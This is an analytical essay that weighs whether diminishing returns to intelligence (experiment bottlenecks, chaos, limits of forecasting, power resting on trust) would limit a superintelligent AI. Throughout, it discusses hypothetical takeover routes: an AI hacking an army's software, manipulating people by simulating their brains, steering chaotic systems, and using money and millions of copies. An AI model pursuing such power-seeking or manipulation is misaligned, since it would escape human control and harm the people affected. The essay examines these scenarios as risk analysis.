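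The last and most important reply is that an AI could search through all the possible technologies and choose the path that needs the least experimentation, even if people would have chosen another. The share of its time spent waiting would then depend on the path as well as the goal. An AI that wanted to disable an army could avoid biology and look for flaws in the army's software, which it could test in seconds on a copy. The reply supports worries about danger more than hopes for medicine, because somebody who wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease can't switch to a different disease with faster experiments.

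Neither page estimates how much waiting all of this would remove. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the constraint is probably "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". That could mean cutting the waiting by half, which would roughly double the pace of a project that is mostly waiting, or by nine-tenths, which would make it about ten times as fast.

### What old data can reveal

The main example of reusing old data in If Anyone Builds It is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it took eight years to test the theory on new data, when Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington had the stars around the Sun photographed during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was about three and a half years. It was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he first predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

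They argue that the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists gave this less credit because astronomers had collected the data before Einstein had the theory, and people are good at fitting theories to facts they already know. A careful reasoner without that weakness could have been confident much earlier. This argument is good, but their second is less persuasive. They say that a civilization with space flight could have tested the theory in less than a day with clocks on satellites, but that estimate leaves out the time needed to build the rocket.

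AISafety.info argues more generally that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more information than noticing it in the first place. Suppose a million theories start out equally likely. It takes about 20 observations that each double the odds of the right theory to make it as likely as all its rivals combined, but only about seven more to make it 99% certain. A scientist who has good reason to single out the right theory may therefore already have most of the evidence needed to be confident in it.

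The calculation assumes that the available observations can distinguish between the theories, and often they can't. *Could a superintelligence deduce*, an essay by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, makes this argument against a passage in Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, and might even guess it from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

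According to titotal, the first few frames would reveal a lot. Two views of a turning apple suggest that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions, and a third shows that objects can accelerate. After that the gains shrink fast, because the 21st frame contains almost nothing new.

More frames wouldn't help with gravity either. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a mistake in converting force to acceleration, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects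 in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance, shielded from the wind.

Yudkowsky could reply that he claimed only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity. Einstein's route to the theory began with the observation that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, so a superintelligence might list the theory as a possibility. But it couldn't rely on the theory without some reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and a webcam provides none. One alternative in the essay is that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

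The essay also grants that no real AI would be so short of information. An AI with internet access could look up the laws of physics. The example therefore refutes the idea that intelligence can make do with almost any data, a stronger claim than any on the two FAQ pages. It also fits the history of general relativity. Einstein needed little data, but one crucial piece was a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had found with telescopes and very long records. Existing records contain the answers to some questions but not others, however intelligent the reader is.

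### Simulation, testing and private knowledge

An AI that knows the laws of physics still can't calculate everything that follows from them. Suppose a physicist wants an exact description of 28 electrons in a salt crystal, using a coarse grid with ten points along each axis. The grid has 1,000 points and the electrons affect one another, so the description needs 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

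Physicists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones tend to take more computing time. If a calculation takes one minute for 100 electrons and the time grows as the cube of their number, 10,000 electrons take about two years. If a more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons and the time grows as the fourth power, 10,000 take about 19,000 years. A smarter physicist might find a much better approximation or avoid the calculation entirely. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating their electrons. But some problems may have no such shortcut.

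Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, made a related argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, November 2023). He writes that a computer can look ahead in chess because the rules are simple and both players can see everything, but that inventing something is different. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials before he found a good light bulb filament, and Lee expects that a superintelligence would also need years of trial and error, with a lot of human help.

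Lee put this to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could avoid many tests by choosing designs that work despite uncertainty, just as Lego blocks click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee thought this overrated ideas relative to the work of turning them into products.

Lee told readers in the comments on Understanding AI that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Like Kelly, he thought that people would always have to check simulations against the real thing. He added that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications. One reader answered that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time by simulating the designs and using what they learned from earlier buildings, without putting up prototypes first.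 The reader added that a dangerous AI could still need some tests, as long as it needed few enough to outmanoeuvre people.

Engineers can build a skyscraper without a prototype, which is a good counterexample to the claim that complicated new things always need one. They can do this because they know the materials well and can leave large safety margins, while a rocket has to be light and works close to its limits. An AI could probably skip most of the testing for something similar to what people already build, but it could skip much less for a new kind of machine.

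Lee also argues that AI will run short of knowledge. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading 180 more, because they mostly repeat what she has learned. He suspects that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks. Much of the knowledge that matters in the economy is in people's heads and private databases. He argues that rocket companies would therefore have the best AI for rockets, armies wouldn't share what they know with a rogue AI, and no single AI could take over.

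This is a decent reason to doubt that one AI will know everything. It is a weaker argument for a limit on AI in general, because companies and researchers give private documents to the AI systems they use. One of Lee's readers also pointed out that someone at the frontier of every field could probably come up with many ideas that specialists miss.

*Contra EY*, a post on the forum LessWrong replying to Yudkowsky, predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of human workers. The post points to how long earlier technologies took to develop. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and the first mass-produced one appeared 23 years later. Vaccines based on mRNA took 36 years to get from the first synthesis to mass production. But the people developing these technologies often lacked money, customers or the right idea, so these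 figures don't measure how long the necessary experiments took. By the post's own account, Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The post also mentions that AlphaFold couldn't predict how proteins combine with one another or with other molecules, but by 2024 a newer version was predicting many such combinations.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so mathematics is a good place to see what AI can do mainly by thinking. Progress has been quick. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. The following year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten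 new results, each of which the company said solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results drew on recent ideas without citing them properly.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Independent mathematicians haven't verified most of the claims. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

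If most of these results hold up, they are strong evidence that AI can go beyond human knowledge without new data, at least in mathematics. Lee could answer that mathematics is like chess, because both have fixed rules and no hidden information. A much stronger system might therefore make major advances in mathematics and still be unable to work out how a cell ages.

Mathematics also has a slow step, which is checking results. Experts usually take months or years to accept a major one. If a proof takes three hours to produce and three months to review, producing it instantly would bring its acceptance forward by only three hours. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found one of the papers so hard to follow that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the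 bin".

Software can speed up part of the checking. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. This is the kind of faster test that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. People still have to decide whether a result is new or important, because Lean can't determine that.

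### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether they could complete three tasks that model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

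Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to show that AI helped or hurt. AI may have helped people grow cells, since 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

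The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

The trial's designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial was too small to settle much. At the actual success rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models for untrained people, but weak evidence against a modest one.

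The trial is much weaker evidence about stronger systems. Some failures, such as the wrong DNA sequences, were plainly failures of intelligence that a better model might avoid. Others came from a lack of hands-on experience, which better advice may not fix. The trial can't separate the two because it compared AI with no AI, not weaker models with stronger ones. An AI that directed skilled technicians or robots would also face different obstacles from one that advised beginners.

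### A disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had led the discovery of a "novel enzyme system" in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent noticed that the gene for an odd-looking enzyme was next to a repeating DNA pattern somewhat like the one in CRISPR. Anthropic estimates this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

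Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had made the key finding more than a year earlier, but hadn't published it. The team had used Claude regularly for three years and shared important findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and that Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified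 the enzyme itself.

If Anthropic is right, Claude took less than a day to find something that a specialist team had also considered worth years of study. If Mestre's worry is justified, the case is poor evidence of independent discovery, but it shows how private knowledge of the kind Lee describes can reach an AI company. Either way, the pattern was in data that people had already collected, which supports the claim that old data contains undiscovered answers.

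The 21-hour search was the part of the work best suited to AI. Nobody yet knows what the system it found does or whether it can edit genes, and the research hasn't been peer reviewed. If finding a promising system takes two months and turning it into a working tool takes another five years, cutting the search to a day would save about 3% of the total time. A much more intelligent AI might save far more by designing better experiments or picking a candidate that needs fewer of them, but the search didn't test either ability.

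## How much does chaos limit prediction and control?

Chaos can make a question about the future unanswerable even for someone who knows every relevant law of nature, whereas a five-year experiment eventually produces a result. A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. For example, two pinballs launched almost identically soon end up in different parts of the machine, unlike golf balls, which usually land near each other when struck almost identically.

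### What better measurements buy

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the present is wrong by a small amount d. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is about

d × e^(kt)

where k is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance D, which takes a time of

(1/k) × ln(D/d)

Halving the starting error extends the forecast by ln(2)/k, the time an error takes to double. The gain is the same however small the error already is. Making measurements a thousand times better amounts to about ten halvings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors double every day and a half, that extends the forecast by about 15 days. Another 15 days would require measurements a million times better than the original ones.

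Heninger (2023), who studied chaos for AI Impacts, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely would let the player predict only eight or nine more bounces.

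Weather is harder to predict than the formula suggests, because k isn't constant. Errors in small features, such as a single storm cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as a whole weather front, and then spread to the large ones. A forecaster who removes the large errors is left with small ones that double sooner, so each halving of the error extends the forecast by less than the one before. The last column of the table shows the effect if each extension is 20% shorter than the last, a made-up figure chosen for illustration.

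| Improvement in measurement | Extra days if every halving buys 1.5 days | Extra days if each halving buys 20% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 14.9 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 times | 29.9 | 7.4 |

In the middle column, a forecast can reach any date if the measurements are precise enough, though the precision required would be absurd. In the last column, even perfect measurements would extend the forecast by no more than 7.5 days.

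### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little higher. One group calculated that cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others found limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them, and averaging many forecasts may extend the limit to about 23.

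AI has made forecasts within this window better, and they take much less computing power. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained one that made useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. They point out that, by an earlier estimate, this kind of forecasting would need 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day like today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks learn more general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another. The 10³⁰-year figure therefore applies only to the first method, and people who calculate the limits of intelligence can easily make the same mistake of considering only one method.

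In physics-based models, tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as chaos theory predicts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no such burst of growth in the AI models. They attribute this to the training data, which leaves out small and fast features. They tested the explanation on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step showed the burst, but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow ones at wider intervals. The AI model Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version did so for only 2.0. The hourly version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its own errors may also have had more chances to build up. More detail can evidently make a forecaster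 worse, although a sufficiently intelligent one could ignore it.

Vonich and Hakim think the two-week limit may be wrong. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that had followed to adjust the starting state given to GraphCast, another AI model, so that its forecast fitted better. This reduced the average error ten days ahead by 86%. For 61 of the starting times they fitted a longer period, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33.

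Nobody can make these adjustments for tomorrow's forecast, because they require knowing the weather in advance. Many of them also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, which could use only part of the data, the error in its four-day forecast fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Their experiment shows that a model can follow the real weather for about a month if it starts from the right state, but not that better instruments would find that state.

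Even 27.5 days is only about three times as far as current forecasts reach. Greater intelligence could probably improve on the day-by-day weather forecasts that people make with computers, but only slightly, and no amount of it is likely to make it possible to predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

### The AI Impacts investigation

AI Impacts published a set of essays in 2023 that apply this reasoning to superintelligence. The main one, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), questions the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people at nearly everything. It gives two reasons a superintelligence might not do much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The essay concentrates on hard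 tasks, and argues that proving a system is chaotic also proves that it "offers diminishing returns to intelligence".

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of a task that is too hard for anyone, and chess as one of intermediate difficulty, because computers have beaten the best people at it since 1997. It also lists other systems that are or may be chaotic, including solar storms, food webs and financial markets. Markets are also hard to predict because traders who discover a pattern make money from it until it disappears.

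The claims about people matter most. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in single neurons, small networks of neurons and sense organs. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below nine flashes a second, each flash produced the same response. Above nine, only every second response matched, and above twelve only every fourth. Above fifteen, the responses became chaotic. The evidence for whole brains is much less clear. Electrical recordings show chaos during epileptic seizures, but scientists disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

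AI Impacts concludes that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within about a second. A superintelligence therefore couldn't manipulate someone by simulating their brain, trying thousands of sentences on the copy and picking the one that worked. AI Impacts claims less about societies. Traffic can be chaotic, the evidence that markets are chaotic is doubtful, and historians still argue about whether one person can change the course of history.

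This is a good argument against one way of manipulating people, but the step from chaotic neurons to unpredictable behaviour is weak. Chaos in somebody's neurons doesn't stop a friend from predicting what they will order for lunch, and AI Impacts accepts that people can foresee some human behaviour long in advance. A con artist needs to know roughly what greedy or frightened people tend to do, which doesn't require a simulation. AI Impacts suggests checking how well the most skilled human brainwashers do, but hadn't done this when it published the essay.

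The investigation's conclusions are also too modest to support an argument that AI is safe. Heninger and Johnson write that many tasks undoubtedly leave plenty of headroom. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. They cite as evidence that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts considers their conclusion unlikely and replies that chief executives may need other qualities more, such as charisma. It thinks chaos makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller than one might expect, but doesn't bring it close to zero.

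### Steering instead of forecasting

Most replies to the investigation concern the difference between predicting a system and controlling it. The formula for chaotic growth describes a system that nobody touches after the first measurement. Suppose instead that errors double every day and a half, and that somebody can reduce the error to a fixed size d once a day. The error grows by a factor of about 1.6 between corrections, so it never exceeds about 1.6d. Without corrections, it would grow about a millionfold in 30 days. The controller only has to predict one day ahead, however long the plan is.

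Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and avoid the bumpers, where they would lose track of it. A reviewer of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong version of Heninger's essay, repeats a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. The reviewer cites no record, but the general point doesn't depend on the number. Heninger described this way of playing in a footnote, as a sign that players have to work around chaos. His critics answer that working around chaos is a skill, and that he never showed the limit of that skill.

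A commenter on the pinball essay argues more generally that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but control systems that aren't very intelligent hold it in place by reacting quickly. In rock-paper-scissors, no intelligence can outguess someone who chooses at random, but a robot hand with a high-speed camera can win by seeing which shape the person is making.

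These examples support the claim that machines could control systems that people can't predict. They give less support to the claim that returns to intelligence stay high, because the machines succeed through speed. If a simple controller that reacts in a thousandth of a second can control the system, making it more intelligent adds little.

AI Impacts also accepts that people can control some chaotic systems. According to *Chaos in Humans*, the controller has to send in signals of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and do so faster than the disturbances grow. For a brain, that could mean making more than one correction a second, some of them at microscopic points inside the skull. For weather, it would mean adjusting something such as cloud seeding every day, presumably on a huge scale. A system can therefore be controllable in principle even when nobody has the equipment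 to control it.

One commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong version of the main essay, points out that a controller also has to stay in contact with a chaotic system, which otherwise stops doing what the controller wants. If chaos in someone's mind meant that an AI had to keep influencing them, a week away in the countryside might be enough to end its control. The commenter adds that opponents who react quickly can cancel small interventions, and can make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers. If a guard rolls dice to decide when to patrol, no intelligence can predict when he will go, though a burglar with a good enough camera can still see him leave.

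Chaos rules out the most extravagant takeover stories. AI Impacts begins with one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with deadly nanotechnology. Such a plan requires accurate predictions over months with no chance to correct anything. Chaos would hinder an AI much less if it had an internet connection, money and millions of running copies, because it could check how its plan was going and change it.

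An AI could also rely on systems that people have built to be predictable. Engineers design roads to keep traffic flowing smoothly. Computer circuits treat any voltage in a certain range as a one and any in another range as a zero, which removes small errors before they can grow. Plans that run through software, factories and bank accounts mostly avoid chaos for this reason. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply, notes that the argument from chaos would apply equally well to people, who nevertheless make plans that work. To rule out a takeover, someone would have to show that humanity has already found nearly all the regularity in the world and that no plan for a takeover could avoid chaotic systems, and nobody has shown this. The reply doesn't measure how much regularity remains either, so it rebuts the claim that chaos guarantees safety but doesn't show that AI is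 dangerous.

The simplest reply is that a mind can be far from omniscient and still be far more capable than we are. Another commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that does what 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people would do if they worked together at 100 times human speed. It couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but humanity would be hopelessly outmatched. This convincingly answers the claim that chaos puts us near the limit of what is possible. It shows less about returns to intelligence, because most of this AI's advantage comes from numbers and speed. A commenter on the pinball essay makes a related point about Go, where even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Someone replied that people are doing their best to give AI systems as many starting advantages as they can.

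### How good can forecasts of human affairs become?

An agent that wants power cares more about elections, wars and markets than about storms. Nobody can calculate how long errors in political forecasts take to double, so the best evidence is how much forecasts have improved when better forecasters made them.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) reviews research on human experts to judge how much an AI could improve on them. Experts become good when their field is regular enough to learn and they find out quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters get this feedback, but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. Some psychologists concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They argued that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became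 Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that no one could have said how.

Forecasts over months had more room for improvement. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the European Union. The organizers used Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gets 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. These scores are equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a probability of 65%, 57% and 81%, respectively. Some of the improvement between years may have come from easier questions.

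Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary forecasters predicted events 100 days away. If politics followed the simple formula for chaos, a forecaster whose errors could grow tenfold before they mattered would need to start with errors a hundred times smaller to predict three times as far ahead. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, and they beat professional analysts who could read classified reports. This suggests that ordinary forecasters were failing at 100 days mainly because of how they reasoned, not because of chaos.

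Sotala expects AI to do better still, partly because people can keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how events will unfold, and a machine could handle thousands. But his own examples suggest that choosing the right factors may matter more than adding new ones. One professor forecast Poland's move to a market economy fairly well with three causes, and superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people.

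He also looks at whether greater intelligence keeps helping people who are already highly intelligent. In a long study of gifted children, 3.8% of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1% of ability later earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of those in the highest quarter and 19% of those with one-in-10,000 ability. The rate in the general population is about 1%. Patent rates show no sign of levelling off in this range, though a patent is a poor measure of power, and gifted children also tend to get better schooling and contacts.

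Sotala concludes that an AI couldn't make a single plan that covers every possibility, but wouldn't need to. An expert chess player doesn't work out the whole game before the first move, and still beats a novice by responding better as the game develops. This argument is persuasive, but his claim that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible is weaker. He bases it on finding no firm lower limit on the time required, and the absence of a known limit is little reason to expect a takeover that fast.

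Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world gradually, took the opposite view of forecasting in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI was behind at the time, and in February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead. It projected that AI might overtake Metaculus's professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

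Progress has been faster than that, at least on other tests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, found that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

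These results show that AI can match the best human forecasters, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it will never do much better than them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that the July finding means the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and compares tournament wins to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. (Its author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has little reason to play down the results.) If AI systems keep improving at other tasks while their forecasts stay near the level of superforecasters, that would be good evidence of a low ceiling. It is too early to tell, because AI systems reached that level only a few months ago.

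The contests also leave out the forecasts a planner needs most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes questions about whether something will happen from questions about what would happen if somebody acted. An AI seeking power would constantly have to answer the second kind, such as whether bribing a particular official would get it a permit. AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The institute's experts think AI has improved but is probably still behind the best superforecasters.

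Predictions could be very valuable even if chaos limited their accuracy. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets, and stakes a tenth of their money each time, would typically have about 150 times their starting money after 1,000 independent bets. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played a large part. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, made a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 over about three months.

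This kind of advantage lasts only while other people keep taking the losing side. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate the consumer prediction markets soon. Each system would then bet mostly against others about as good.

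## Does power come from intelligence or from trust, authority and institutions?

The social form of the diminishing-returns objection is that power comes mainly from other people's cooperation, and that beyond some point being cleverer does little to secure more cooperation. For example, the superforecasters who beat professional intelligence analysts gained no control over foreign policy by doing so. Presidents and ministers kept that control, though many of them would probably have done badly in the contest.

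### Patel on brains and authority

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence, in a conversation, as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts that he had made intelligence another word for power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He suggests that extreme power may be less closely related to this skill than to height.

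Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives him a lot of authority. An hour after leaving office, he is as intelligent as he was before but can no longer order an air strike. Patel thinks games such as Go encourage the intuition that power comes from intelligence, because they isolate strategic reasoning from everything else that matters in politics.

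He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and so could be good at politics. But he argues that companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks has little to do with power. His objection is therefore partly a prediction about training, which would be wrong if companies put as much effort into AI that negotiates, sells and manages people.

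Patel also argues that intelligence pays off more for societies than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel thinks this is because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

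*Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity* compared countries' results in international school tests with measures such as scientific achievement and gross domestic product, and found that productivity rose faster at higher levels of ability. This is some evidence of increasing returns to intelligence, but comparisons between countries can't easily separate cause from effect, since rich countries can afford better schools and food, which raise test scores.

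Patel concludes that automated companies will outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and that this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. This is a good reason to doubt stories about a lone genius machine, but not to expect people to stay in charge. One reader replied that an AI that can copy itself and share memories is already a collective, and that AIs can communicate with each other far more easily than with people. A million copies of an AI could run a research programme together, but they still couldn't give one another things that only people can grant, such as elected office.

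### A broader meaning of "intelligence"

*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers people who say that charismatic politicians and pop stars are more successful than nerds. It accepts that they often are, but uses "intelligence" to mean "the property that separates humans from mice" rather than the one that separates nerds from jocks. Charisma, like engineering skill, comes from the brain. Artificial intelligence in this sense would include whatever lets people walk on the moon, move a crowd to tears or aim a rifle.

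The reply is useful against anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a physicist with no social skills, but it also makes it much harder to test the claim that intelligence brings power. If every mental trait that helps people succeed counts as intelligence, the physicist, the pop star and the demagogue are all evidence for its importance, and hardly any successful person could be evidence against it. The claim isn't quite true by definition, because a mind could in principle have far more of all these traits and gain little from them. But this definition is close to the one Patel had to abandon, and Carlsmith deliberately left "achieving objectives" out of his own.

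A definition also can't determine which skills AI systems will have. Yudkowsky and Soares can define AI as the whole package, but companies might build systems with superhuman skill at programming and only average skill at winning trust. There are decent reasons to expect better than average skill at winning trust, since language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including speeches, sales letters and accounts of palace intrigue. When the Effective Altruism Forum republished Patel's essay, a reader wrote that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's intuitive grasp of people. That seems plausible, but it depends on the training, and the FAQ page gives no evidence about that.

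Property, legal rights, votes, and a long record of keeping promises are sources of power that exist outside anyone's brain. An intelligent agent might acquire them, as intelligent people sometimes do, but it would need time and usually other people's consent. Calling charisma a kind of intelligence doesn't show how much faster a more charismatic agent could get that consent.

### Does more ability keep helping people?

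Studies of people can at least test whether higher cognitive ability stops helping at some point. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Higher ability was associated with better results on most measures, and they found no level beyond which it stopped helping or did harm.

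The relationship was mostly a straight line, so each extra point of ability went with about the same improvement as the one before. But the line explained only between 0.2% and 26% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome, so most of the differences in people's lives weren't explained by their test scores. Letting the line bend explained only about another 0.1% on average, which is good evidence against a threshold within the normal range.

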